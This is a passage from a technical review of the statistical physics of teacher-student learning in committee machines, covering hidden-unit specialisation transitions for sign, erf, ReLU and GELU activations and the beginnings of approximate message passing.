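Later papers leave its status unclear. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, extend the theorem to a class of models that includes simplified attention networks. They assume smooth, bounded functions and vanishing noise, and refer to the 2018 proof for the remaining steps, without discussing the inequality. Defilippis and colleagues restate the theorem for networks of fixed width and credit it to Aubin and colleagues and to two papers from 2020, one by Barbier and Galen Reeves and one by Reeves alone. The only technical condition they mention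 is the infinitesimal side information about the teacher's weights. This suggests they regard the inequality as unnecessary, but their summary contains no proof and does not identify the paper that removes it. The cautious reading is that the formula is proved for $K=1$, but depends on one unproved condition for larger fixed $K$.

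## The specialisation transition in committees with sign units

In a sign committee with two hidden units and Gaussian weights, the optimal learner begins to specialise gradually, at about 2.04 examples per input dimension. In a large committee it specialises abruptly, at about 7.65 examples per weight, and its error hardly changes over most of the range below that threshold. Both numbers follow from the free-entropy formula, but physicists had already found the abrupt transition by the early 1990s, first with a cruder method.

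### How physicists found the transition

In *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine* (1992), Schwarze and Hertz compared tree committees with fully connected ones, both with many hidden units and far more inputs than hidden units. Their student is a network drawn at random with probability proportional to $e^{-E/T}$, where $E$ is the number of training examples it gets wrong and the formal temperature $T$ sets the noise in training. At $T=0$ only networks without training errors remain, so for noiseless labels the student is a draw from the posterior.

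Schwarze and Hertz solved the tree committee machine with the replica method. With continuous weights, the error falls smoothly at every temperature, and at $T=0$ it approaches $1.25/\alpha$, twice the error of a perceptron with the same amount of data per weight. With binary weights (each +1 or −1), the student jumps from poor to perfect generalisation. At $T=1$ the jump comes at 1.98 examples per weight, and the poor solution remains as a metastable state up to 3.56. In simulations with nine hidden units, they slowly added and then removed training examples, and the student switched at a different point in each direction, as one expects when two states coexist. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, later allowed for replica symmetry breaking at low temperature and put the end of the metastable state at 2.79, which disagrees with Schwarze and Hertz's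 estimate.

For the fully connected committee, Schwarze and Hertz used the annealed approximation, which replaces the average of $\ln Z$ by the logarithm of the average of $Z$. Rare datasets can dominate the average of $Z$, so the approximation is reliable only at high temperature. The results were quite different from those for the tree. With little data, every student unit has the same small overlap with every teacher unit, and the error levels off at about 0.206. With more data, a specialised solution appears, and with still more it becomes the best one, so the error drops suddenly. This happens for both continuous and binary weights. Schwarze and Hertz attributed the difference to the fully connected committee's permutation symmetry, which the tree lacks.

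A year later Schwarze and Hertz, in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, reported the replica calculation for the fully connected committee, which Schwarze published in detail in a separate paper. It confirmed that the error reaches a plateau when $n$ is of order $d$, and that the jump needs $n$ of order $Kd$. The annealed approximation had placed the jumps at considerably different amounts of data and did not capture how the height of the plateau depends on the temperature. In both calculations, the unspecialised state remains metastable however much data the student has.

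Their simulations of binary committees with 5 and 15 hidden units agreed well with the predicted plateau, but at low temperature the students stayed on it past the point where the theory predicted a jump. Schwarze and Hertz also trained a committee of three tanh units by backpropagation, a case their theory did not cover. The error averaged over 50 runs fell smoothly because the average mixed runs that had found a specialised solution with runs stuck in an unspecialised one.

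### Two hidden units

For $K=2$, let $s=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2$ and $\delta=(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2$ be the scaled sum and difference of the teacher's two activations. For a new input, $s$ and $\delta$ are independent standard Gaussians. The two units disagree exactly when $|\delta|>|s|$, so the label is 0 in that case and $\operatorname{sign}(s)$ otherwise.

An unspecialised student has no information about $\delta$, which sets a lower bound on its error. Suppose it can compute $s$ exactly. The units then agree with probability $u=P(|\delta|<|s|)$, and the best prediction is $u\operatorname{sign}(s)$. Since $|s|$ and $|\delta|$ have the same distribution, $u$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the mean square of the prediction is $1/3$, while that of the label is $1/2$. The error is half the difference, $\frac12\left(\frac12-\frac13\right)=\frac1{12}\approx0.083$, and only a specialised student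 can go below this. A student without any data has an error of 0.25.

The label depends on the difference between the weight vectors only through $|\delta|$. If a student has a small overlap $q_d$ with this difference, its value of $\delta$ has correlation $q_d$ with the teacher's, but the correlation between the squares is only $q_d^2$. The improvement in predicting the labels is therefore proportional to $q_d^2$. So is the penalty for learning the difference, because $\frac12[q_d+\ln(1-q_d)]\approx-\frac14q_d^2$. Near the unspecialised solution the free entropy is then

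$$f\approx f_0+\big(\alpha b-\tfrac14\big)\,q_d^2,$$

where $b$ is a positive number that depends on how well the student knows the sum. The unspecialised solution becomes unstable when the bracket turns positive. Aubin and colleagues find that this happens at $\alpha\approx2.04$ for Gaussian weights, and that the error falls quickly afterwards. With $d=10{,}000$ it takes about 20,400 examples, roughly one for each of the 20,000 weights.

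A learner can recover a teacher with binary weights exactly from a finite amount of data per weight, which is impossible with continuous weights. A binary teacher with two units has one of $2^{2d}$ equally likely weight settings, so identifying it takes about $2d$ bits. A label is 0 half of the time and +1 or −1 a quarter of the time each, so it carries at most 1.5 bits. No learner can therefore identify the teacher with fewer than $2/1.5\approx1.33$ examples per input dimension. Aubin and colleagues calculate that the optimal learner identifies the teacher at $\alpha\approx1.54$, jumping directly from the unspecialised state to zero error. This threshold is above 1.33 because a student that has learned part of the sum can predict some labels, and predictable labels carry less information.

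Approximate message passing starts to specialise only at $\alpha\approx1.58$ and reaches zero error only at 1.99. The optimal transition must come first, because the algorithm stays in a metastable state until that state becomes unstable or disappears. With a single order parameter, a peak of the free entropy disappears when it merges with the valley between it and the next peak. The free entropy then rises all the way to the next peak, which must therefore already be higher.

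### Overlaps and error in a large committee

The free-entropy formula simplifies again when $K$ is large. In matrix notation, overlaps with equal diagonal and equal off-diagonal entries take the form

$$q=q_d\,I+\frac{q_a}{K}\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of $K$ ones. The factor $1/K$ has a geometric reason. The teacher's weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other, and so are those of a posterior draw. If every student unit had the same overlap $r$ with every teacher unit, the normalised sums of the two sets of vectors would have overlap $\frac1K\cdot K^2r=Kr$. This cannot exceed 1, so $r$ is at most $1/K$. In general, the overlap between the two sums is $q_a+q_d$, and it lies between 0 and 1. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, give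 a related argument: with larger off-diagonal overlaps, the $K(K-1)$ correlations between different units would make the variance of the output diverge.

The error follows from the vote totals. Let $u^*=\frac1{\sqrt K}\sum_l\operatorname{sign}(h^*_l)$ be the teacher's scaled total and $u$ the student's. For large $K$ they are jointly Gaussian with unit variance. The signs of two standard Gaussian numbers with correlation $q$ have correlation $\frac2\pi\arcsin q$. The $K$ matched pairs of units therefore contribute $\frac2\pi\arcsin q_d$ to the correlation between $u$ and $u^*$. The $K(K-1)$ unmatched pairs have overlaps of only $q_a/K$, for which the arcsine is nearly linear, and together they contribute $\frac2\pi q_a$. The total is

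$$c=\frac2\pi\,(q_a+\arcsin q_d).$$

Two such Gaussian numbers have opposite signs with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$, so the misclassification rate of a posterior draw is

$$\varepsilon=\frac1\pi\arccos\left[\frac2\pi\,(q_a+\arcsin q_d)\right].$$

Aubin and colleagues report this quantity as the Bayes-optimal error. The majority vote has a lower error, $\arccos(\sqrt c)/\pi$. In predicting labels, a large committee therefore behaves like a single perceptron whose overlap with its teacher is $c$.

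### The plateau

When $n$ is of order $d$, the optimal learner has $q_d=0$ and learns only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors. This sum consists of $d$ numbers, whatever the width of the committee, so a few dozen examples per input dimension determine it well and $q_a$ approaches 1. At that point

$$\varepsilon=\frac1\pi\arccos\frac2\pi\approx\frac{0.881}{3.142}\approx0.28.$$

The student then stops improving. Further examples refine its estimate of the sum, but that estimate was already almost exact. The labels also depend on how the sum divides into $K$ separate vectors, and this dependence acts as noise for a student that has not learned the division.

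In the same state, the majority vote of the posterior has a lower error of $\arccos(\sqrt{2/\pi})/\pi\approx0.206$, so about a quarter of the 28 per cent comes from drawing one network at random instead of taking the vote. One can obtain 0.206 more directly. If only the summed weight vector is known, the best guess is the sign of $\sum_l h^*_l$, which is the output of a perceptron. The scaled sum of the $K$ activations has correlation $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ with the vote total, the same as a standard Gaussian number has with its own sign. A perceptron with the exact summed weight vector therefore disagrees with the teacher on 20.6 per cent of inputs.

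This equals the plateau in the 1992 annealed calculation, where the student was a single network rather than a vote. Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, points out that if the weight vectors of a large committee share a common component, the committee gives almost the same output as a perceptron along that component. In the annealed solution the overlaps with the teacher are of order $K^{-3/4}$, larger than the $1/K$ possible with perpendicular student units. The student's units must therefore share a component along the teacher's sum, and the student in effect becomes the best perceptron. At $T=0$ the student is a posterior draw, whose units are as independent as the teacher's, and the error is 0.28. In the replica calculation the plateau falls as the temperature rises. This fits with a gradual change from 0.28 towards 0.206, since the annealed approximation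 becomes exact at high temperature.

### The jump

When $n$ is of order $Kd$, the sum is essentially known, so $q_a+q_d\approx1$ and only $q_d$ remains to be found. Let $\Psi_1$ be the function $\Psi$ of the single perceptron. The free entropy per weight is then, up to terms that vanish for large $K$,

$$F(q_d)=\tilde\alpha\,\Psi_1(c)+\tfrac12\big[q_d+\ln(1-q_d)\big],\qquad c=\frac2\pi\,(1-q_d+\arcsin q_d).$$

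Setting its derivative to zero gives the fixed-point equation

$$\frac{q_d}{1-q_d}=\frac{4\tilde\alpha}{\pi}\,\Psi_1'(c)\left[\frac1{\sqrt{1-q_d^2}}-1\right].$$

The unspecialised solution $q_d=0$ satisfies this equation for every $\tilde\alpha$. For small $q_d$ the left side grows like $q_d$ and the right side only like $q_d^2$, so any other solution must lie at a finite distance from zero. Aubin and colleagues find that specialised solutions first appear at $\tilde\alpha\approx7.17$, with $q_d\approx0.82$. The unspecialised solution still has the higher free entropy there. The specialised solution overtakes it at $\tilde\alpha\approx7.65$, where the optimal learner's $q_d$ jumps from 0 to about 0.93.

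The jump occurs because a little specialisation is almost useless in a large committee. Since $\arcsin q_d\approx q_d+q_d^3/6$, the correlation $c$ grows only as $q_d^3$, while the penalty grows as $q_d^2$. At $\tilde\alpha=7.65$, the penalty for a student with $q_d=0.1$ is more than five times its gain in predicting the labels, and the two are equal at $q_d=0.93$. With two hidden units, both the gain and the penalty are quadratic at leading order, so with enough data the gain exceeds the penalty even for very small $q_d$, and the transition is continuous. In a large committee, the quadratic gain per example is smaller by a factor of about $K$. Aubin and colleagues show that the unspecialised solution therefore stays stable at least as long as $n$ is much smaller than $K^2d$, and message passing remains stuck there.

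The penalty also explains why the transition needs $n$ of order $Kd$. To specialise, the student has to learn $K-1$ further directions, with $d$ weights each, from ±1 labels that carry at most one bit each. At the jump, the penalty is about 0.89 per weight, and specialising raises the student's log-probability of the correct label by about 0.116 per example on average. Making up for the penalty therefore takes $0.89/0.116\approx7.7$ examples per weight, in line with the critical value. Defilippis and colleagues find the same scaling for optimal specialisation in wide committees with a noisy linear output and general activation functions.

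Binary weights lower the critical value considerably. On the plateau, each new label gives the student about 0.43 nats of information. Specifying a binary teacher takes $\ln2\approx0.69$ nats per weight, so about $0.69/0.43\approx1.6$ examples per weight identify it completely. The optimal learner then jumps from the plateau to zero error. A student with Gaussian weights cannot make this jump, because perfect alignment would carry an infinite penalty.

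After the jump, the error of a posterior draw with Gaussian weights approaches $1.25/\tilde\alpha$, exactly as in a tree committee, and the error of the majority vote approaches $0.88/\tilde\alpha$. The angle $\theta$ between matched weight vectors shrinks faster, as $1/\tilde\alpha^2$. A small $\theta$ gives about $K\theta/\pi$ hidden units the opposite sign from their counterparts. These changes add up like a random walk, so the committee's error is proportional to $\sqrt\theta$.

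A committee with $K=100$ and $d=10{,}000$ has a million weights. Solving the large-$K$ equations for Gaussian weights gives these misclassification rates for the optimal state:

| Examples $n$ | Examples per weight $\tilde\alpha$ | State | Posterior draw | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | unspecialised | 44% | 35% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | unspecialised | 31% | 23% |
| 1 million | 1 | unspecialised | 28% | 21% |
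| 7.65 million, before the jump | 7.65 | unspecialised | 28% | 21% |
| 7.65 million, after the jump | 7.65 | specialised | 20% | 14% |
| 50 million | 50 | specialised | 2.5% | 1.8% |

The specialised solution exists from 7.17 million examples onwards. Between one million and 7.65 million examples, the error of a posterior draw falls by less than half a percentage point.

These figures are approximate for a network of this size. The large-$K$ formulas ignore ties, which occur in about 8 per cent of votes in a committee of 100, so the formulas describe a committee of 101 better. The derivation also takes $d$ to infinity before $K$, whereas here $K=\sqrt d$. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues take the limits in the same order, and regard applying such formulas when $K$ grows as $d^\delta$, with $0<\delta<1$, as a consistent but heuristic extension.

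## How the activation function and training noise change the transition

A large committee of sign units specialises abruptly because a little specialisation barely improves its predictions. Physicists have compared other types of hidden unit mainly in the soft committee machine, whose output is a real number. With three or more S-shaped units, the transition is still a jump. With ReLU units, specialisation grows gradually from zero, although the behaviour is more complicated when training is nearly noise-free.

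Unless stated otherwise, the labels below are noiseless, the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular to each other, and all weight vectors have length $\sqrt d$.

### Training temperature

Most of this work concerns a student drawn at random with probability proportional to

$$P_0(w)\,e^{-\beta E(w)},\qquad E(w)=\tfrac12\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}\big(f_w(x_\mu)-y_\mu\big)^2.$$

As in Schwarze and Hertz's work on sign committees, the training temperature $T=1/\beta$ sets the amount of noise, but $E$ is now a squared error instead of a count of mistakes. Gradient descent with random noise of the right strength, known as Langevin dynamics, produces this distribution if it runs for long enough.

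If the teacher adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to its labels, each example contributes a factor $e^{-(y-f)^2/2\sigma^2}$ to the posterior, which therefore has the same form as the student's distribution. When $T=\sigma^2$ and $P_0$ is the distribution the teacher came from, the student is a draw from the posterior, and its error is twice the Bayes-optimal error.

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues show what happens when the second condition fails by replacing the prior with weight decay, a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ in the training loss. This penalty matches a teacher with standard Gaussian weights when $\beta\lambda=1$. For S-shaped units and label noise of variance $10^{-4}$, the matched student specialises at one example per weight. Weaker weight decay raises the error before the transition but does not change where the transition occurs. Stronger weight decay delays the transition,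 and a strong enough penalty prevents the student from specialising.

For noiseless labels, the matching temperature is zero. A student at a positive temperature $T$ gives the data too little weight, because it treats the labels as if they had noise of variance $T$. At $\beta=1$ this assumed noise has variance 1, while the output of a large ReLU committee has a variance of only 0.34. Results at positive temperature therefore describe noisy training, and the best possible student can need far fewer examples.

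### Two approximations that avoid replicas

The annealed approximation, which Schwarze and Hertz also used for sign committees, averages $Z$ instead of $\ln Z$. The examples then contribute independent factors, and the calculation needs only the overlaps within a single student and between that student and the teacher. It omits the overlap between two students trained on the same data, so it misses any agreement between them that comes from fitting the same chance features of the data.

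The high-temperature limit is simpler still. It lets $\beta$ go to zero while $n$ grows, so that the product $\beta\tilde\alpha=\beta n/(Kd)$ stays fixed. Each example then has a tiny effect, and there are so many of them that $E$ is almost exactly $n$ times the generalisation error $\varepsilon$. The differences between datasets enter at order $\beta^2n$, which vanishes in this limit, so the annealed approximation becomes exact. The typical student minimises

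$$\beta\tilde\alpha K\,\varepsilon-s,$$

where $s$ is the logarithm, per input dimension, of the volume of weight settings with the given overlaps.

In the high-temperature limit, training and generalisation errors coincide, so the theory cannot describe overfitting. Only the product $\beta\tilde\alpha$ matters, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the number of examples. This cannot hold down to $T=0$, where it would imply that a student needs almost no data.

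In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) compared both approximations with the exact replica theory of the perceptron. The approximations worked very well when the student could represent the teacher's rule perfectly, but failed in general when it could not. Seung and colleagues assumed that the favourable result would extend to multilayer networks. It extended only partly to sign committees, where the annealed calculation predicted the jump but put it in the wrong place.

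### S-shaped units

*Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) uses the high-temperature limit to study committees with a fixed number of hidden units. The activation function is $\operatorname{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that closely resembles the hyperbolic tangent. The paper assumes that all matched pairs of student and teacher units have the same overlap, and that all unmatched pairs share a second value. The difference $m$ between the two values again measures specialisation.

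With $K=2$, specialisation starts continuously at $\beta\tilde\alpha\approx23.7$, and $m$ then grows as the square root of the distance from this point. With $K\ge3$ the transition is first-order. For $K=5$, a specialised solution appears at 44.3 and becomes the best one at 46.6, while the unspecialised solution remains metastable up to 62.8. The case $K=2$ differs because swapping the student's two units exchanges the matched and unmatched overlaps, which turns $m$ into $-m$, so the free energy can contain only even powers of $m$. With three or more units, no swap reverses the sign of $m$, and a cubic term can produce a jump.

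For large $K$ the whole problem reduces to one variable. A student with $\beta\tilde\alpha$ of order one already knows the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, and its free energy per hidden unit is

$$F(m)=\beta\tilde\alpha\,\varepsilon(m)-\tfrac12\ln(1-m^2),$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{erf}}(m)=\frac13-\frac{1-m}{\pi}-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac m2 .$$

At $m=0$ the error is $\frac13-\frac1\pi\approx0.015$, the height of the plateau. For small $m$, specialisation lowers the error by only $m^3/(24\pi)$, while the penalty from the second term of $F$ is $m^2/2$. Specialisation therefore begins with a jump, as in a large sign committee. The specialised solution appears at $\beta\tilde\alpha\approx61.0$ and becomes the best one at 69.1. Biehl and colleagues show that the unspecialised state remains metastable up to $\beta\tilde\alpha=4\pi K$, where the number of examples is of order $K^2d$.

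To check the theory at a lower temperature, they ran Monte Carlo simulations of networks with 50 inputs at $\beta=0.8$. These simulations change the weights at random and accept or reject each change according to its effect on $E$. With $K=2$, the overlaps formed a single group at $\beta\tilde\alpha=15$ and two groups at 40. With $K=4$, they formed one group at 30 and two at 60. The value of 60 corresponds to 15,000 examples for 200 weights and is above $4\pi K\approx50$, the point beyond which the unspecialised state is unstable. The results therefore confirm that both kinds of state exist, but they do not show the two coexisting at the same amount of data.

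Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik (1998) removed the restriction to high temperature in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft–Committee Machines*. Using the replica method and assuming replica symmetry, they found that the large committee has a first-order transition at every temperature. As the temperature goes to zero, the critical value approaches $\tilde\alpha=1$, where there are as many examples as weights and the student jumps from the plateau straight to zero error. Each noiseless real-valued label gives one equation for the unknown weights, so $Kd$ labels plausibly suffice to determine them.

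The replica solution contains a transition that the two simpler methods cannot detect. In the unspecialised state, independently drawn students begin to resemble each other unit by unit, although none of their units resembles a particular teacher unit. This happens at 6.18 examples per weight for $\beta=100$ and at about 139 for $\beta=10$. At the transition, the training error jumps upwards while the generalisation error stays on the plateau. Ahr and colleagues warn that replica symmetry may fail here and that the true transition may occur earlier.

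### Stochastic gradient descent on a fixed dataset

Networks are rarely trained by sampling from a thermal distribution, so Ahr and colleagues asked when a theory based on such sampling could apply to practical training. They argued that it can if the training algorithm reaches each weight setting with a probability that depends only on that setting's training error. All settings with the same training error are then equally likely, as they are in the thermal distribution. The generalisation error that goes with a given training error must therefore be the same in both cases, even though the algorithm has no temperature.

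They tested this with a student of ten erf units and 150 inputs, trained on a fixed set of 7,500 examples, five per weight. At each step they drew one example at random, took a gradient step and restored the length of the weight vectors. Training repeatedly reached plateaus where both errors stayed nearly constant. For small learning rates, the pairs of errors on these plateaus were close to the theoretical curve, some near its unspecialised branch and others near its specialised branch. Above a learning rate of about 2, the generalisation error could be much higher than predicted, and the student's units became strongly correlated.

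This is good evidence that the theory describes the states where stochastic gradient descent stays for a long time. It does not test where the transition occurs, because the curve includes unstable and metastable solutions, and Ahr and colleagues found no formula connecting the learning rate to a temperature. The theory does not tell us how many examples this algorithm needs to specialise, or how long it takes.

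### Why ReLU units differ

Two decades later, Oostwal, Straat and Biehl made the first comparison with ReLU units in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (2019). They repeated the high-temperature calculation and found that the ReLU transition is continuous for every width $K$. The critical value of $\beta\tilde\alpha$ is about 6.1 for $K=2$, 6.2 for $K=10$ and exactly $2\pi\approx6.28$ for large $K$.

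The large-$K$ value follows from the same free energy $F(m)$ with a different error function:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{ReLU}}(m)=\frac14-\frac{\sqrt{1-m^2}+m\arcsin m}{2\pi}\approx0.091-\frac{m^2}{4\pi}.$$

The gain from specialisation, $\beta\tilde\alpha\,m^2/(4\pi)$, is now quadratic, like the penalty $m^2/2$. The two are equal at $\beta\tilde\alpha=2\pi$, where the unspecialised state becomes unstable. Since the error function contains only even powers of $m$, there is no cubic term to cause an earlier jump.

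One can trace the even powers to the shape of the activation function, because

$$\max(0,x)=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12|x|.$$

The linear part depends only on the sum of the weight vectors, which the student has already learned on the plateau. The student can distinguish the individual units only through $|x|$, which has the same value for $x$ and $-x$. A student unit pointing away from its teacher unit therefore fits this part as well as one pointing towards it. An S-shaped odd function such as erf has no even part, and its first term after the linear one is cubic.

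The same symmetry explains an odd result in Oostwal and colleagues' calculation. Past the transition there are two competing solutions, one with $m>0$ and an "anti-specialised" one with $m<0$. In the second, each student unit points away from its teacher unit, and small positive overlaps with all the other units make up the missing linear part. For finite $K$, this solution generalises slightly worse than the first and cannot generalise perfectly. In the limit of large $K$, the two solutions have the same error.

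ReLU's convexity, which erf lacks, does not explain why its transition is continuous. *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis* (Richert, Straat and colleagues, 2023) found that the transition is also continuous for the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero and is not convex. Like ReLU, GELU is the sum of $x/2$ and an even function. When Richert and colleagues mixed in any amount of erf, the transition became discontinuous, as expected from erf's cubic term.

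In the high-temperature limit for large $K$, the unspecialised state loses its stability at

$$\beta\tilde\alpha=\frac{1}{\langle g''\rangle^2},$$

where $\langle g''\rangle$ is the average second derivative of the activation function for a standard Gaussian argument. ReLU bends only at zero, which gives $\langle g''\rangle=1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and again $2\pi$. For the standard GELU the formula gives 5.58, the value that Richert and colleagues report. For any odd function the average is zero, and the state never becomes unstable on this scale.

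But a nonzero average does not guarantee a continuous transition. *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) gives a counterexample from a related problem, in which a committee memorises random ±1 labels without a teacher. With the activation $\operatorname{erf}(x)+0.05x^2$, the symmetry between the units breaks in a jump at 3.57 examples per weight, before the symmetric state would become unstable at 7.09. The quadratic term is too small to cause a continuous transition before the erf term causes the jump.

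### ReLU committees at greater width and lower temperature

Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, extended the high-temperature theory to networks of any width. They replaced the individual overlaps with three sums, taken over the overlaps among student units, the student-teacher overlaps, and the squared student-teacher overlaps. As long as the teacher is much narrower than the input dimension, a continuous transition remains near $\beta\tilde\alpha=2\pi$, even if the student has half or twice as many units as the teacher, or more units than inputs. When the teacher's width is a finite fraction of the input dimension, they find that the error decreases smoothly, without a transition. When student and teacher are both as wide as the input, the error stays at about 0.011 regardless of the amount of data.

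The results for narrow teachers agree with those of Oostwal and colleagues up to the transition and slightly past it. The results for wide teachers are much less certain, because Afanah and Rosenow close their equations by neglecting the squared overlaps between different student units. Each of these is tiny, but a student as wide as its input has so many that, for random weight vectors, they would add about $1/(8\pi)\approx0.04$ to the error, more than three times the predicted plateau. Nguyen and Barbier, whose theory is built for such widths, do find sharp transitions there.

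In their 2026 paper, Afanah and Rosenow turned to low temperatures and solved the large ReLU committee with the replica method. The transition remains continuous, at

$$\tilde\alpha_c=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}=2\pi\,(T+0.091).$$

In the second form, the part of the labels that an unspecialised student cannot explain can be read as noise with a variance equal to the plateau error of 0.091. The high-temperature limit neglects this variance relative to $T$. At $\beta=1$ this makes little difference, since the approximation gives a critical value of 6.28 examples per weight instead of 6.85, but at $\beta=10$ it gives 0.63 instead of 1.20. At zero temperature the critical value is 0.57.

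With abundant data, the activation function hardly affects the error. Close to the teacher, $E$ is roughly quadratic in the $Kd$ weights, and each weight adds $T/2$ to it on average. Dividing by $n$ gives an error of $1/(2\beta\tilde\alpha)$, the law Afanah and Rosenow obtain for ReLU.

A continuous start does not exclude a later jump. At $T=0$ the student is a posterior draw, so one can use the free entropy of the optimal learner. For noiseless real-valued labels and large $K$, it is, per weight and up to a constant,

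$$-\frac{\tilde\alpha}{2}\ln\varepsilon(q_d)+\tfrac12\big[q_d+\ln(1-q_d)\big].$$

With the ReLU error function, specialisation begins at $\tilde\alpha=0.57$, in agreement with the replica result. As $q_d$ approaches 1, the error shrinks in proportion to $1-q_d$, and the two logarithms combine to $\frac12(1-\tilde\alpha)\ln(1-q_d)$. Once $\tilde\alpha$ exceeds 1, this expression grows without limit as $q_d \to 1$, so perfect recovery becomes the best solution. When $\tilde\alpha$ reaches 1, $q_d$ has risen to only about 0.83 and the error is about 0.03. The optimal ReLU student therefore starts to specialise gradually but finishes with a jump at one example per weight, where an erf student makes its only jump.

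Pérez Ortiz and colleagues report a different kind of discontinuity in their replica calculation, where the ReLU transition is continuous at $\beta=10$ but first-order at sufficiently low temperature. Before the jump, their students are in a memorisation state like the one in the erf committee, where students resemble each other but not the teacher. Weight decay probably explains the disagreement with Afanah and Rosenow. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues keep $\lambda$ fixed as $\beta$ grows, so $\beta\lambda$ moves ever further from its matched value of 1. Afanah and Rosenow fix the length of the weight vectors, which makes the zero-temperature student Bayes-optimal. The Nishimori identity then requires two students to overlap with each other exactly as much as with the teacher, which rules out a memorisation state.

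The papers use the letter $\alpha$ for two different quantities, so their critical values are comparable only after conversion:

| Source | Hidden units | Method | What the source calls α | Critical value | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biehl and colleagues | erf, K = 2 | high temperature | βn/(Kd) | 23.7 | continuous |
| Biehl and colleagues | erf, K = 5 | high temperature | βn/(Kd) | 46.6 | first-order |
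| Biehl and colleagues | erf, large K | high temperature | βn/(Kd) | 69.1 | first-order |
| Ahr and colleagues | erf, large K | replica, T → 0 | n/(Kd) | 1 | first-order |
| Oostwal and colleagues | ReLU, K = 2, 10, large | high temperature | βn/(Kd) | 6.1, 6.2, 2π | continuous |
| Richert and colleagues | GELU | high temperature | βn/(Kd) | 5.58 | continuous |
| Afanah and Rosenow, 2025 | ReLU, teacher much narrower than input | high temperature, summed overlaps | βn/(Kd) | about 2π | continuous |
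| Afanah and Rosenow, 2026 | ReLU, large K | replica, any T | n/(Kd) | 2π/β + 0.57 | continuous |
| Pérez Ortiz and colleagues | ReLU, large K, weight decay | replica | n/(Kd) | depends on β and λ | continuous at β = 10, first-order as T → 0 |

Even after conversion, the smaller values for ReLU do not show that it needs less data, because multiplying an activation function by a constant $c$ divides the high-temperature critical value by $c^2$. Oostwal and colleagues advise against comparing the values for different activations.

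### Are ReLU units easier to train?

Oostwal and colleagues suggest that ReLU students should be easier to train because they have no poorly performing metastable state to get stuck in. The equilibrium results partly support this. At moderate and high temperatures, the unspecialised ReLU state becomes unstable as soon as specialisation becomes favourable. With many erf units, the corresponding state stays stable until the number of examples is of order $K^2d$. The anti-specialised state might also trap a ReLU student, but in a wide network this would barely increase its error.

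However, the equilibrium distribution does not describe how long training takes. A student with nearly zero overlaps can linger at an unstable point because the slope of the free energy vanishes there. Oostwal and colleagues trained networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units, and observed the expected pairs of competing states for both activations. To save time, they started each run from weights that slightly favoured one of the two states, so the simulations did not test the escape from a start that favours neither, on which the claim depends. Conversely, stochastic gradient descent did reach specialised states in Ahr and colleagues' erf committee, at an amount of data where the unspecialised state is metastable.

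The comparison also depends on whether success means specialising or reaching a low error. In a wide committee, an unspecialised erf student has an error of 0.015, compared with 0.333 for a student whose weights are unrelated to the teacher's, so less than 5 per cent of the initial error remains. For ReLU, the errors are 0.091 and 0.341, so about 27 per cent remains. The erf student is more likely to get stuck, but at a much lower error, because erf units are nearly linear over most of their typical inputs. A ReLU student has more to gain from specialising, and this larger gain also makes its transition continuous.

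## Message passing and the gap between possible and feasible learning

The free entropy gives the best learner's error, but not a way to compute its predictions. Averaging over the posterior directly would mean going through a number of weight settings that grows exponentially with $d$. Approximate message passing (AMP) estimates the same average in a series of steps that each take little computation, and theorists can calculate its performance exactly in large networks. AMP reaches the Bayes-optimal error in some committees, but in others, including large committees of sign units, it stays unspecialised even with far more data than is needed in principle to tell the units apart.

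### The algorithm

Aubin and colleagues derived AMP for committees from belief propagation, which passes whole probability distributions between the unknown weights and the examples. AMP keeps only their means and covariances. For each input $i$, it stores an estimate $\hat w_i$ of the $K$ weights attached to that input and a $K\times K$ covariance matrix $\hat C_i$ for the uncertainty in that estimate. For each example $\mu$, it stores an estimate $\omega_\mu$ of the teacher's $K$ activations, the covariance $V_\mu$ of that estimate, and a vector $e_\mu$ that measures how far the label shifts the estimate in each direction.

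An iteration first updates the examples and then the weights. For Gaussian weights, the guess for each example is

$$V_\mu=\frac1d\sum_{i}x_{\mu i}^2\,\hat C_i,\qquad \omega_\mu=\frac1{\sqrt d}\sum_i x_{\mu i}\,\hat w_i-V_\mu\,e_\mu^{\text{old}}.$$

AMP then takes the label into account. It treats the activations $h$ as Gaussian with mean $\omega_\mu$ and covariance $V_\mu$, works out their mean given the label, and sets

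$$e_\mu=V_\mu^{-1}\big(\mathbb E[h\mid y_\mu]-\omega_\mu\big).$$

For a single sign unit with $V=1$ and the label +1, $e$ is 0.06 if the guess is $\omega=2$, which has the right sign, and 1.14 if it is $\omega=-0.5$, which has the wrong sign, so labels that contradict the guess change the weights most.

The second half of the iteration collects these pulls for each input:

$$\Sigma_i=\Big(-\frac1d\sum_\mu x_{\mu i}^2\,\frac{\partial e_\mu}{\partial\omega_\mu}\Big)^{-1},\qquad T_i=\hat w_i+\frac{\Sigma_i}{\sqrt d}\sum_\mu x_{\mu i}\,e_\mu.$$

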